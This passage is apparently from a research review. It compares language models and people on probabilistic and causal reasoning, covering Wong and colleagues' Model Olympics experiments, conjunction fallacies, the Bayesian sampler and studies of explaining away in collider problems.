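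As a benchmark, the researchers repeatedly split the participants into two random halves and measured how well one half matched the other. They got similar results when they repeated the distribution analysis with *total variation distance*, which measures how much two distributions fail to overlap but ignores how far apart they are.

### Which model came closest to people

Overall, the MSA matched people's judgments more closely than the language model did. In all three experiments, its R² with people was generally within the range found between halves of the human sample, and its distributions were about as close to people's as people's were to each other. That range was wide because people's judgments were noisy, so matching it is a less demanding test than it might seem. In Experiments 1 and 2, the hand-written models were also generally closer to people than the language model was.

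In many cases, the language model's direct answers and its chain-of-thought answers were more like each other than like people's answers. Writing out some reasoning did not lead this model to judgments like those of people or programs.

The gap was wider for canoe racing than for tug-of-war, although the two sports have the same causal structure. Wong and colleagues suggest that the language model did better on tug-of-war because that kind of story was in its training data. For the biathlon, there was no clear gap between how well the language model and the programs matched people.

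The biathlon result doesn't fit the idea that language models fall behind as situations become less familiar, since the researchers had included the biathlon as the most novel sport. They point out that it was unfamiliar to the participants but probably not to the language model, which was trained on plenty of text about skiing and shooting. That may be right, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result. Chance could also explain it, because the researchers randomly drew the six patterns of results separately for each sport, and the canoe stories may have included more of the patterns that a language model gets wrong. The participants also all judged the biathlon last, when they may have been tired.

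Comparing Experiments 1 and 2 shows how much leaving out the explanations mattered. People's answers changed little for most questions, which suggests that they supplied much the same details themselves. Their answers changed more for canoe racing, where they seem to have imagined more ways for strength and effort to combine than the MSA produced. The MSA's answers changed very little overall. Wong and colleagues give R² values of at least 0.99 between its strength estimates in the two experiments and at least 0.95 for its predictions. The values for effort and accuracy were lower, at 0.83 in tug-of-war, 0.92 in canoe racing and 0.76 in the biathlon.

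The gap between the MSA and the language model was largest in Experiment 3, where someone else had added a fact to each story. This result bears most directly on the theory's predictions, but Experiment 3 also differed from Experiment 2 in other ways. It began as a pilot, before the other two experiments. It included matches between single athletes, which give evidence that is easier to interpret, and it asked how strong an athlete was rather than where they ranked out of 100. The added facts probably explain much of the wider gap, but no one was shown the same nine stories without them, so their effect can't be separated from that of the other differences.

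None of the models fully reproduced the shape of people's answers. People's clicks tended to bunch around a few values, usually near the programs' most likely answers. The language model's answers also bunched, but often around the wrong values. The MSA's answers were smoother and less certain than people's.

### Over-reacting to one surprising result

The researchers noticed that the language model often gave too much weight to a single upset. In one canoe story, athlete A is usually on a team that beats athlete C's team, but loses to C's team once, in the fourth race. People judged C to be weaker than average, but both versions of the language model rated C as particularly strong and expected C's team to beat A's in a new race.

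In a similar biathlon story, athletes Q and L beat teams that include N in four rounds out of five, losing only the second. The language model tended to rank N above both of them and to expect N's team to win next time. Because N's only win came early, a habit of favouring the latest result wouldn't explain these answers.

A small loss of confidence would have been reasonable. In the two-rower puzzle, four wins and a loss would leave the odds at 64 to 1. The odds are less clear in the stories, which involve teams instead of single rowers and give no rate of slacking, but it is hard to find assumptions under which one loss should outweigh four wins. An explicit program avoids the mistake because its calculation includes every result and allows for upsets caused by low effort or poor shooting.

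Wong and colleagues chose the two stories to illustrate a pattern they had noticed by inspection, and they did not count how often it occurred. A model that misread who had won a race would also give answers like these.

The language model's answers in the canoe story are consistent with each other, since C's team should be the favourite if C really is strong. The model still failed at integration, because it weighed the evidence badly.

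### The claim about retrieval and integration

These findings led Wong and colleagues to suggest the asymmetry between retrieval and integration. They write that language models may be "relatively less able to integrate that evidence into a locally coherent world model" than people are.

The language model can evidently retrieve what is needed, because the same model writes the MSA's descriptions, and those are usually sensible. But without a program to do the calculation, its answers are less like people's. The argument is that the difference must come from the coherent inference the program adds.

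The researchers offer a second explanation, that writing a program makes the model attend to the causes in a story instead of superficial features of the wording. If so, the benefit comes from setting up the problem well, before any calculation. They leave the question of which explanation is right to future work.

### Extra help for the MSA

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the program, because the two systems' prompts also differed. Before each canoe story, the MSA's prompt included complete worked examples about tug-of-war, the biathlon, synchronised diving and, in the first two experiments, a student exam. Each example ran from the story through the background description to the finished program. The plain language model saw only the instructions for participants and the story.

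The tug-of-war example matters most, because tug-of-war and canoe racing work in the same way. To write a good canoe program, the MSA had to do little more than change pulling to rowing. It had no such close match for the biathlon, where it showed no clear advantage over the language model. For tug-of-war it had the canoe example, but the plain language model's training may already have covered that kind of problem. The examples could therefore explain the differences in results between the sports about as well as unfamiliarity does. Wong and colleagues report that the MSA's programs often followed the examples too closely and that it had trouble introducing new kinds of variable.

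The examples also weaken the evidence that the MSA retrieves relevant knowledge well. In Experiment 2, it was supposed to supply the missing details about effort from background knowledge, but the examples from other sports had already shown it how effort works. That may be one reason its answers changed so little between the first two experiments.

The MSA had its biggest lead in Experiment 3, where it also relied on the ready-made functions for before and after. The plain language model received no comparable fix for its own mistakes. A system that needs such functions has a weakness in building models of new situations, which is what an MSA is for.

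A fairer test would give the plain language model the description that the MSA had just written and ask it for the eight answers without a program. If its answers were still unlike people's, the likely cause would be the calculation. If they came as close to people's as the MSA's did, most of the MSA's advantage would come from the description. The chain-of-thought version was meant to be roughly this test, but the model had to write its reasoning without the worked examples.

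### Newer models

Llama-3.1-70B dates from 2024, and Wong and colleagues did not test any reasoning models. They withheld the full set of stories to keep them out of training data while they prepared an extended version of the paper. In a later abstract for the 2025 NeurIPS conference, they again report that the MSA outperforms the language model alone. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of all three experiments with current models.

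*Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with people on similar sports stories. The MSA's programs had an R² of 0.769 with people's answers. Llama-3-8B, a much smaller language model than the one in the original study, scored 0.509. It scored 0.775 after training on the answers of thousands of automatically written programs, although the test stories used patterns of results that were not in its training.

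The trained model matched people's judgments on these stories as well as an MSA does, without writing or running a program when it answered. This counts against the idea that human-like answers require an explicit program during reasoning. But the model learned from programs, so the result does not show that ordinary training would produce the same ability.

Zhang and colleagues also edited one story step by step, reversing a result or swapping two players each time, to gradually increase the evidence that an athlete called Jamal was strong. Even the untrained Llama-3-8B raised its estimate of his strength, though the estimate levelled off too early. Levelling off early is a milder fault than the reversals in the canoe and biathlon stories, but this result comes from a single story.

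Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far more capable model, did worse than the untrained Llama-3-8B in the same study. But the researchers scored it only against the programs' answers, which can be questionable, and not against people's. In one sample story about pickleball, Tariq and Leo win two of their three doubles matches and narrowly lose the third in a strong wind. Asked for the chance that they would comfortably win a rematch in calm weather, the program gives 0 out of 100. Under the models' instructions, a lower number favours the first team, so the program may have been using that scale when the question was about an ordinary probability. A model that answered the question as worded would then lose marks.

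Reasoning models might do better at the inference itself. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) compared language models with 50 people who played an interactive game in a live competition. With extended reasoning, the models matched or exceeded people at inference but not at sampling, which the game also measured. The game had an optimal strategy to compare with, whereas readers of the Model Olympics stories have to decide what matters. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) notes that research on reasoning models has concentrated on mathematics and logic, with few tests on questions without a definite answer.

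Better reasoning also doesn't necessarily make a model more like people. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 language models, released between April 2024 and April 2026, on 258 experiments that researchers had previously run on people. On the text-only experiments, the best model had an average R² of 0.59 with people, compared with 0.93 between halves of the human samples. Larger models were closer to people, but among models with published weights, newer ones were not reliably closer on text after controlling for size. A current model would probably come closer to people on the Model Olympics than Llama-3.1-70B did, but these results give little reason to assume that the gap would vanish.

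### From resembling people to being coherent

Wong and colleagues chose their eight questions to test coherence, but did not score how well a model's eight answers agreed with each other. This is a more basic problem, and rerunning the experiments with the best current model would not fix it.

For the story about Peyton, such a score could have measured whether the model rates Avery and Blake as equally strong and whether it gives the same prediction for both new matches. Neither check requires human data. A model could fail these checks while staying fairly close to the human average, or pass them while rating everyone's strength quite differently from people.

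The researchers did not score retrieval separately either. They read through the MSA's descriptions and programs and found them generally reasonable, with some errors, but did not measure how often the language model retrieved the right variables compared with people. The best indirect evidence comes from Experiment 1, where the background already states that effort varies and how it affects the result. Participants and models therefore had much less to retrieve, and the language model still fell short on canoe racing. This suggests that the difficulty was with integration, but it is not conclusive because the background gives no numbers. A model that treated slacking as very rare would interpret an upset differently from one that treated it as common.

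The human side of the comparison is also uncertain, because all the analyses pool many people's judgments, and pooled judgments can be coherent even when each person's are not. In the two-rower puzzle, "A is faster" and "A slacked in the lost race" must have the same probability. Suppose one person gives them 0.9 and 0.5 and another gives them 0.5 and 0.9. Both people are incoherent, but their average is 0.7 for each statement, which is coherent. A Bayesian program could match that average without describing how either person judged.

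Each participant answered all eight questions about a story, so the data could in principle show whether individuals were consistent. Wong and colleagues mention modelling individual participants as a possible next step. So far, the close match between people and the MSA shows that groups of people answer roughly as a coherent reasoner would, but not whether each person reasons from one consistent picture of the tournament.

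## How consistent people's own judgments are

Wong and colleagues measured language models against people, so their claim about integration depends on how well people integrate what they know. People's estimates of a player's strength from a few results closely follow those of a coherent probabilistic program, but the probabilities they give for several related events often break very simple rules of probability.

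### Judging players from a few results

*Ping Pong in Church* (Gerstenberg and Goodman, 2012) used ping-pong tournaments much like the Model Olympics stories. In its program, written in the programming language Church, each player's strength comes from a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, and stays the same from match to match. In any match, a player has a one in ten chance of being lazy, which halves their strength for that match. A team's strength is the total of its members' strengths, and the stronger team wins.

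Thirty people learned that strength is constant and that players underperform one time in ten. They then saw 20 tournaments of three matches each, and rated the strength of one player, A, after each tournament. Four of the tournaments were:

| Results | How strong people judged A to be |
|---|---|
| A beats B, C and D | Strongest |
| A beats B three times | In between |
| A beats B, who beats C and D | About the same as after three wins over B |
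| A beats B, who loses to C and D | Weakest |

People gave A credit for B's other wins, although A played no part in them. Across all 20 tournaments, the correlation between people's average rating and the program's estimate was 0.98. The median correlation for individual people was 0.92, so the close fit doesn't come only from averaging.

A cruder method would also do fairly well. It gives A one point for each of A's own wins and one for each win by a player A has beaten. A then gets three points for beating B three times, three for beating B once if B beats two other people, and one for beating B once if B loses to them. These scores match people's ratings. Among these four tournaments, the method goes wrong only when A beats three different players. It gives A three points for that too, but people found it more impressive than three wins over B.

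A second experiment is harder to explain with a tally. Twenty people rated A as before, then learned from a commentator who was always right that a certain player had been lazy in a certain match. If B was lazy when losing to A, B's wins over other people are much weaker evidence about A, and people lowered their ratings of A considerably. They lowered them only slightly if B was lazy in just one of three losses to A, and not at all if the lazy player had no connection with A. This is explaining away, which people do only weakly in some simpler problems with three variables. The program needed no changes to handle the commentator's remarks, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with people's (0.86 for the median individual).

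One of the program's predictions failed. It rated A slightly higher when A beat B and B then beat two other people than when A beat B three times, but only 16 of the 30 people in the first experiment did the same. Gerstenberg and Goodman found that the program matched people's average ratings for these tournaments if its rate of laziness was set higher. People may also have assumed a higher rate, though they had read that it was one in ten.

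The bigger limitation is that people answered only one kind of question, so the experiment could not have detected someone who rated A as very strong but also expected A to lose the next match.

Goodman, Tenenbaum and Gerstenberg, in *Concepts in a Probabilistic Language of Thought*, built a general theory around these results. They propose that concepts such as "strength" and "winner" work like functions in a probabilistic program, and that people can recombine these concepts to think about new situations. They introduce the theory with tug-of-war examples, but the tournament data are the ping-pong ratings.

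They also describe experiments with colliding billiard balls, including one with a teleporter. When ball A knocked ball B off course, people judged that A had prevented B from going through a gate if the teleporter would otherwise have carried B there, but not if the teleporter was off, although the balls moved in exactly the same way. People had evidently worked out what would have happened without the collision, even though they had only just learned about the teleporter.

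Goodman and colleagues say their theory describes what people represent and which conclusions follow from it, not how people reach those conclusions.

### Leaving out what doesn't matter

There is also evidence that people simplify situations sensibly. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, start from the same kind of trade-off as Icard and Goodman, but judge a simplification by how well it works as a basis for action:

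value of a simplification = usefulness of the resulting plan − number of details included

Suppose a person loses one point for each extra step they take through a maze and one point for each obstacle they keep in mind. An obstacle is worth keeping in mind if ignoring it would lead to a three-step detour, but not if it sits in a corner that no sensible route crosses.

To test this, the researchers had 161 people steer a dot through 12 mazes, each with a different arrangement of seven obstacles. After each maze, people rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They tended to report more awareness of the obstacles that they should include according to the theory, even when the obstacles disappeared before people started to move.

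To test whether people simply notice whatever is near their route, Ho and colleagues designed mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but important for choosing it. Afterwards, people said which of two places had contained an obstacle. The theory predicted both how often they were right and how confident they were. The researchers also combined its predictions with those of ten alternatives, based on things like visual cues and standard route-search methods. Removing the theory's predictions worsened the fit more than removing those of any alternative.

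This supports the idea that people reason with small models, but the whole maze was in view, so nobody had to recall anything from memory. People also gave no probabilities that could be checked for consistency. Like Icard and Goodman, the researchers leave open how people find a good simplification without first considering every detail.

### Linda and Borg

The best-known evidence that people's judgments can be inconsistent comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They described a woman called Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a former philosophy student who had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They then asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. 85 per cent chose the second, which cannot be more probable because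 every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

When the researchers asked another group which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56 per cent still made the mistake. Training helped only partly. Graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the mistake 36 per cent of the time when they rated the two statements on a scale. Practising doctors made it 91 per cent of the time on average when they ranked a patient's possible symptoms.

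Another of their examples is closer to the Model Olympics. In October 1980, soon after Björn Borg won his fifth Wimbledon title, 93 people ranked possible outcomes by likelihood, supposing he reached the 1981 final. Of these people, 72 per cent ranked "Borg will lose the first set but win the match" as more likely than "Borg will lose the first set".

Perhaps they took "will lose the first set" to mean that Borg would also lose the match. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by showing 56 other people possible sequences of sets and asking which statements each sequence fitted. Nearly all of them said that "will lose the first set" fitted a match in which Borg lost the first set but won overall. That makes a misreading unlikely, though these people weren't judging probabilities.

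Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge how likely an outcome is by how well it fits their picture of Borg, and a comeback fits a champion better than a lost set does. In this report's terms, people retrieved the right fact, that Borg usually won, but failed at integration, which is much the same fault that Wong and colleagues attribute to language models.

How often people make the mistake depends heavily on the form of the question. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were also over 55. Of these students, 65 per cent gave a higher figure for the second question. When the questions instead asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, the rate dropped to 25 per cent, and it dropped to 11 per cent when people answering this version first estimated how many of the men were over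 55. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, so these rates don't show how common such errors are in everyday judgment.

### Probabilities that don't add up

Violations also turn up in questions that nobody designed as traps. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, asked 59 students for the probability that the weather in England on a random day would be icy, frosty, icy and frosty, icy but not frosty, and so on. There were 40 questions, and everyone answered each of them three times. The answers of a coherent person would satisfy

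P(icy and frosty) + P(icy and not frosty) − P(icy) = 0

In studies of this kind, the left-hand side usually comes out above zero, because the two parts add up to more than the whole. But another rule holds up fairly well on average:

P(icy) + P(frosty) − P(icy and frosty) − P(icy or frosty) = 0

Both results make sense if people pull their estimates towards 50 per cent. If P is a person's underlying probability for something, the average answer is then

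(1 − 2d) × P + d

where d is a small number that measures the strength of the pull. In the second rule, two answers are added and two subtracted, so the extra d's cancel. In the first rule, one d is left over.

### How a coherent model can give incoherent answers

Why would people pull their answers towards the middle? Zhu and colleagues suggest that people have a coherent model of the situation but cannot read probabilities directly from it. They can only use it to imagine cases, or recall some, and count how often the event happens. Because a handful of cases is weak evidence, they hedge. This theory is called the *Bayesian sampler*, and its formula is

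estimate = (S + β) / (N + 2β)

N is the number of cases that come to mind, S is the number in which the event happens, and β (beta) sets how much the person hedges. With β = 1, the person judges as if they had seen one extra success and one extra failure.

The researchers' example is a coconut shy, a fairground game in which players throw balls to knock coconuts off sticks. Suppose someone imagines a single throw, which hits the coconut and knocks it off. With β = 1, the formula gives

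P(hit) = (1 + 1) / (1 + 2) = 2/3

P(hit and knocked off) = (1 + 1) / (1 + 2) = 2/3

P(hit and not knocked off) = (0 + 1) / (1 + 2) = 1/3

The last two should add up to the first, but they add up to 1. Imagining more throws narrows the gap but doesn't close it. On average, the sum of the parts exceeds the whole by d = β / (N + 2β), which is still 14 percentage points with five imagined throws.

The theory can also produce conjunction fallacies. Checking whether two things are both true takes more effort than checking one, so people may imagine fewer cases and move their estimates closer to 0.5. Suppose someone's model gives "bank teller" a probability of 0.10 and "feminist bank teller" 0.08. If β = 1 and they imagine eight cases for the first and two for the second, their estimates will average 0.18 and 0.29. This explanation works less well for the Linda problem. People make the mistake more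 often when choosing between two statements than when giving numbers, although a choice should make it easier to use the same imagined cases for both and so avoid the mistake. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people remember only a summary of the cases, and that they imagine more of them when they have to give a precise number.

Hedging makes sense, because a person who has imagined one successful throw shouldn't be certain of success. But people could hedge coherently by adding half an imaginary throw to each of the four possible combinations (hit or miss, coconut knocked off or not). That would give probabilities of 2/3 for a hit, 1/2 for a hit that knocks the coconut off and 1/6 for a hit that doesn't, and the last two add up to the first. Zhu and colleagues suspect that people use the cruder rule because in real life it is often unclear whether a question is about one event or a combination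 of several.

### Inferring the model from the answers

If this theory is right, a person who gives incoherent answers may still have a coherent mental model, because the incoherence could arise when they turn that model into numbers. The same would be true of a language model that gives conflicting probabilities.

It is much harder to show that the coherent model exists. Zhu and colleagues fitted a coherent set of underlying probabilities to each person's answers, then compared ways of distorting those probabilities. They did not include a theory without underlying probabilities in the comparison.

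Even the source of the distortion is uncertain. In a rival theory by Costello and Watts, people sometimes misremember whether an event happened in a case they recall, rather than hedging. If they do so with a fixed probability, their average answers about single events are the same as the Bayesian sampler's. The theories differ on conditional probabilities, such as the chance of frost given ice. The Bayesian sampler fitted most people's average answers better, whether the two kinds of weather were closely or weakly related. But the full spread of each person's answers favoured it only on the assumption that people imagine few cases. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) later extended the approach to choices, confidence and response times.

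Tversky and Kahneman doubted that a coherent model underlies people's judgments. They rejected the statistician Dennis Lindley's remark that "inside every incoherent person there is a coherent one trying to get out". They compared people's judgments to estimates of distances and angles in a landscape, which are unlikely to fit any possible triangle.

Nick Chater, one of the researchers behind the Bayesian sampler, goes further in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), arguing that people have no hidden store of beliefs to consult. They make up their thoughts in the moment, drawing on memories of earlier thoughts, and then mistake the result for something they already believed. On this view, people asked about Linda invent a probability rather than recall one they already held. That would explain why wording matters so much. For instance, people give a different probability that someone is a lawyer if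 the question lists tax, corporate, patent and other lawyers.

Chater's two positions are closer than they look. In *Bayesian Brains without Probabilities* (2016), Sanborn and Chater proposed that a brain can approximate Bayesian reasoning by sampling, without representing or calculating any probabilities. But something has to produce sensible samples. The ping-pong ratings are hard to explain by improvisation alone. People who had just heard that B was lazy adjusted their ratings of A by different amounts depending on how B was connected to A, and they could hardly have had an answer ready for each tournament.

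According to both Chater and the theory that people build small models on the spot, people have no complete model waiting in the mind and have to improvise. Chater thinks they improvise each answer separately, whereas under the small-model theory they improvise one model for a situation and answer every question from it. Existing studies of people don't settle this, because in most of them people answer either one question about each new situation or many questions about a familiar one.

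### Coherent crowds and incoherent individuals

Averaging many people's answers, as Wong and colleagues did, can hide the difference completely. In the puzzle about two rowers, the probability that A is faster and the probability that A slacked in the lost race are both 16/17. Suppose that for each question, everyone imagines a new version of events that fits the results and reports whatever happens in it as certain. In a large crowd, about 94 per cent will say yes to each question, so the crowd's averages are correct and coherent. But every individual is too certain, and about 11 per cent contradict themselves by saying yes to one question and no to the other.

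Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that everyone shares. This is why the violations in the weather study remained after averaging.

Zhu and colleagues fitted three theories to each person's average answers separately: the Bayesian sampler, the memory-error theory, and a version without hedging or memory errors, whose answers would be coherent on average. The coherent version was the best fit for only one of the 59 people, and for none of the 84 people in a second study about different weather. But people in England already know about its weather, so these questions don't require a new model, whereas a story about an unfamiliar sport does.

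A better test would ask each person all the related questions about a new situation several times, with other stories in between so that they couldn't simply repeat their earlier answers. It would need many repetitions. If a person's answers to the same question typically vary by 10 percentage points, a check that combines three answers will vary by about 17. Averaging over three repetitions would reduce this to 10, which is still too much to reliably detect a 14-point violation in one person. Averaging over twelve would reduce it to 5.

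Such data could also show whether a person's errors are linked. If someone rates an athlete unusually highly on one occasion, and their estimates of the athlete's effort and chances in the next match change to fit, the answers probably come from one model, even if the person reports it badly. If each answer varies independently, the person may be improvising each one separately, or drawing a new sample from a stable model for each question. Changing the order and wording of the questions would help distinguish these explanations.

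### What "as people do" can mean

If a "consistent picture" means that each person's stated probabilities obey the rules of probability, people don't meet that standard. They often break the rules even within a single situation, and even when the conflicting statements are next to each other.

Each person may still reason from a coherent model and report it imperfectly. The Bayesian sampler shows how that could work, but the evidence so far also fits other explanations.

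The evidence best supports a more modest meaning of "as people do". People pick out many of the details that matter, and when they learn something new about a small, unfamiliar situation, they tend to revise their judgments in the right direction and by roughly the right amount. A language model that gives one upset more weight than four wins falls short of people in this sense. Testing whether it also contradicts itself more than people do would require asking both the same related questions and checking each person's or model's answers against one another.

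## People and language models answering the same questions

A model that disagrees with people about a canoe race may have reasoned badly or just imagined the athletes differently. Smaller problems make it easier to tell which, because researchers can state the causal graph themselves or work out the best possible answer. On several of these problems, recent language models match people or do better, though often not in the way people do.

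### Two causes of one effect

The simplest graph that allows explaining away is a *collider*, in which two separate causes can each produce the same effect. The 48 New York University students in Rehder and Waldmann's 2017 study answered problems of this kind about society, the weather and the economy. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) reprints one of them. In its imaginary world, high urbanization causes high socio-economic mobility because cities offer opportunities. Low interest in religion also causes high mobility, because greed goes unrestrained and people accumulate wealth. Suppose mobility and urbanization are both low. How likely, from 0 to 100, is low interest in religion?

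Rehder and Waldmann chose subjects that the students probably knew little about. They also varied the direction of each link, so that some students read that high urbanization causes low mobility. The students learned the links, took a test on them, and then answered 11 types of question with a diagram of the graph on the screen:

| What the student knows | What the student judges | Questions |
|---|---|---|
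| Whether each cause is present | The effect | 3 |
| Whether one cause is present, and nothing about the effect | The other cause | 2 |
| The effect is present; the other cause is present, absent or unknown | One cause | 3 |
| The effect is absent; the other cause is present, absent or unknown | One cause | 3 |

Because the problems give no rates, no single answer is right or wrong, but some combinations of answers are inconsistent. To check for this, researchers often use a formula called the *leaky noisy-OR*:

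P(effect | causes) = 1 − (1 − b) × (1 − m₁)^C₁ × (1 − m₂)^C₂

C₁ is 1 if the first cause is present and 0 otherwise, and m₁ is the probability that this cause produces the effect when it is present. C₂ and m₂ are defined the same way for the second cause. The "leak", b, is the probability that something unmentioned produces the effect. The effect is absent only if every possible cause fails to produce it, so the formula multiplies the probabilities of failure and subtracts the product from 1.

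Here are two reasoners who both think each cause is present half the time. One relies on the stated causes (b = 0.1, m₁ = m₂ = 0.8), and the other thinks unmentioned causes matter a lot (b = 0.4, m₁ = m₂ = 0.5).

| Judgment | Relies on the stated causes | Allows for other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Effect, given neither cause | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Effect, given one cause | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Effect, given both causes | 0.96 | 0.85 |
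| Cause 1, given the effect but not cause 2 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Cause 1, given the effect and cause 2 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Explaining away (the difference between the last two) | 0.35 | 0.09 |

Both reasoners are coherent, so weak explaining away is not in itself a mistake. The second reasoner explains away much less because the effect has so many other possible causes that it was never strong evidence for cause 1.

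A different mistake is easier to identify. If the two causes are independent and nobody knows whether the effect occurred, learning about one cause should not change the probability of the other. The size of this *Markov violation* is

| P(cause 1 | cause 2) − P(cause 1 | no cause 2) |

where the outer bars mean that only the size of the difference counts. It should be zero for any values of b, m₁ and m₂.

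### Models that follow the stated rule more strictly

The students explained away only weakly (about 0.1). They also clearly violated the Markov condition, tending to think that one cause was more likely if the other was present. Other experiments have found similar patterns. Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020) note in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* that people generally explain away, but less than the causal structure predicts.

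Most of the 20 or more models that Dettki and colleagues tested in 2026 had Markov violations close to zero and showed more explaining away than the students did. They still ranked the answers in much the same order as the students. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, reached about 0.85 for the best-matching models.

The researchers also measured how much each model relied on the stated causes by subtracting the leak from the average strength of the two causes. The two reasoners in the table would score 0.7 and 0.1. Most models scored higher than the students. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored close to the maximum of 1, meaning it treated each stated cause as enough to produce the effect and expected almost nothing else to produce it. A few models scored lower than the students when they answered directly, but about the same as the students when they used a chain of thought.

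The students seem to have assumed that things the problem didn't mention, such as good schools, could also raise social mobility. This difference is closer to retrieval than to integration, because it concerns what goes into the causal graph before anyone starts calculating. The problems never said whether to ignore unmentioned causes, so it is unclear who was right. Treating the stated causes as the only ones works well in a puzzle, but could lead to mistakes when diagnosing a patient or a broken machine.

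Of the four models that Dettki, Lake and colleagues tested, the two older ones did worse. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus explained away more than the students did, but GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro wrongly rated one cause as more likely when the other was present. These two also linked the causes more strongly than the students did when the effect was unknown.

*Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025), a short workshop paper that came between the two studies, gives two figures for the students' explaining away, −0.00 in one place and 0.09 in another. The first is almost certainly a mistake, because the paper also reports that 27 of 30 models (some of them the same model at different settings) explained away at a level above zero, but only 24 exceeded the students. If the students' level had been zero, all 27 would have exceeded it. The 0.09 figure also agrees with the roughly 0.1 in the 2026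 study.

### How inconsistent the students were

The students' Markov violation looks like a real inconsistency, though the wording of the task might excuse it. Dettki and colleagues print a model prompt in which both causes "can independently bring about" the effect. This could mean only that each cause works without the other's help, not that the causes occur independently. If the students read something similar, they could reasonably have assumed that city dwellers tend to be less religious. But Rehder and Waldmann varied the directions of the links, so real-world associations like this one should mostly have cancelled out.

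The students' other answers suggest that they also explained away too little. Dettki, Lake and colleagues fitted a causal model to each student's answers, using a formula similar to the noisy-OR. With the average fitted values, the effect has a probability of about 0.23 with neither cause, 0.71 with one and 0.95 with both. At those probabilities, explaining away should be about 0.18, nearly twice what the students showed. The comparison is rough because averaging the fitted values doesn't give exactly the same result as averaging the answers.

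Part of the gap may come from how the answers were entered. The students moved a slider that started at 50, while the models typed a number. If the students didn't always move the slider far enough, the differences between their answers would have shrunk, including the one that measures explaining away. But this can't explain the Markov violation, because pulling two equal answers towards 50 leaves them equal.

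A theory called the *mutation sampler* could explain both patterns. In this theory, as in the Bayesian sampler, people judge probabilities by imagining cases. They start with a case in which everything is present or everything is absent, then change it step by step. With enough steps they would arrive at the right probabilities, but if they stop early, most of the cases they have imagined still resemble the first one. The two causes then seem to occur together more often than they should. This theory fitted the students' answers slightly better than the causal model alone, and also improved the fit for three of the four older language models.

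### Whether the 11 answers fit together

Dettki also came close to testing coherence directly, by fitting a noisy-OR model to ten of a respondent's 11 answers and using it to predict the remaining one, for each answer in turn. If all 11 answers come from one causal model, the predictions should be good. Their R² was 0.937 for the students. The median for the language models was 0.933 when they answered directly and 0.941 with a chain of thought, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.99. The least consistent was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, at 0.277 when it answered directly.

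The models' scores are impressive because each prompt contained only one question, so a model couldn't refer to its earlier answers the way Llama-3.1-70B could in the sports stories.

The test is lenient, however. The students scored 0.937 despite their Markov violation, which no noisy-OR with independent causes can reproduce. Large differences, such as whether the effect is more likely with two causes than with none, affect the score much more than subtle ones. The students' score also appears to describe them as a group. When Dettki, Lake and colleagues fitted a causal model to each student separately, its predictions had an average correlation of only about 0.77 with that student's answers (an R² of roughly 0.6). Averaging hides much of individuals' inconsistency here too.

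### Meaningless names and irrelevant text

A model might answer questions about cities and religion by drawing on its knowledge of sociology, or even of the 2017 paper. To make this harder, Dettki and colleagues wrote a version that replaced the variable names with random ten-character strings. They also wrote versions with irrelevant text added, either meaningless Latin filler or sentences from one of the other subjects, such as a remark about interest rates in a problem about the weather. Each model answered every version directly and with a chain of thought, for a total of eight conditions.

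Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned in almost the same way in all eight. It must have relied on the stated links, because it could hardly have had any prior knowledge of variables called "u8jzPde0Ig" and "xLd6GncfBA". When the prompt contained irrelevant text, many other models explained away less and a single causal model fitted their answers less well, especially if the variable names were also meaningless. Markov violations also became more common, though they remained rarer than among the students. Much of this decline disappeared when the models wrote out a chain of thought.

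No students answered the versions with random names or irrelevant text, so the study doesn't show whether people would have coped better or worse.

### Everyday predictions

Unlike the collider problems, ordinary predictions don't come with a causal graph. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* presents ProbCOPA, a set of 210 predictions that each pair a short statement with something that might follow from it. For instance, if there is a drought, how likely is it that the crops will perish? How likely is it that the water will become contaminated? The researchers took 105 questions from an older test, in which people chose the more likely of two outcomes, and asked about each outcome separately.

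Between 25 and 30 people rated each prediction from 0 to 100, using a guide that described ranges of scores in words, such as "likely" for 66 to 84. Eight reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated each prediction 30 times using the same guide.

The models agreed well with people about outcomes that people considered very likely or very unlikely, but seldom gave ratings near the middle of the scale. GPT-5 gave such ratings more often than the other models, but it also avoided the very middle. Randomness in people's middling ratings doesn't explain this difference, because when 30 new people rated a sample of 30 predictions, their average ratings had a correlation of 0.98 with the original group's.

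Each model's ratings also varied far less than people's. For each of the 210 predictions, Gemini 3's 30 ratings were less spread out than the human ratings. Turning up the models' *temperature*, a setting that makes their output more random, didn't fix this, and some models began producing endless strings of nonsense before their ratings varied as much as people's. Asking the models to answer as different kinds of people or changing how much they reasoned made little difference. When the ratings of all the models were pooled, their spread was closer to that of people's ratings but still didn't match it.

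These results are easy to over-interpret, because 30 people differ in their experience and in how they use a scale, while 30 answers from one model all come from the same network. It would be fairer to compare the model with one person who answered the same question 30 times, forgetting each answer, and whose answers would probably vary less than those of 30 different people. A model that gives 85 every time could be as uncertain about the outcome as a person who gives 85 once.

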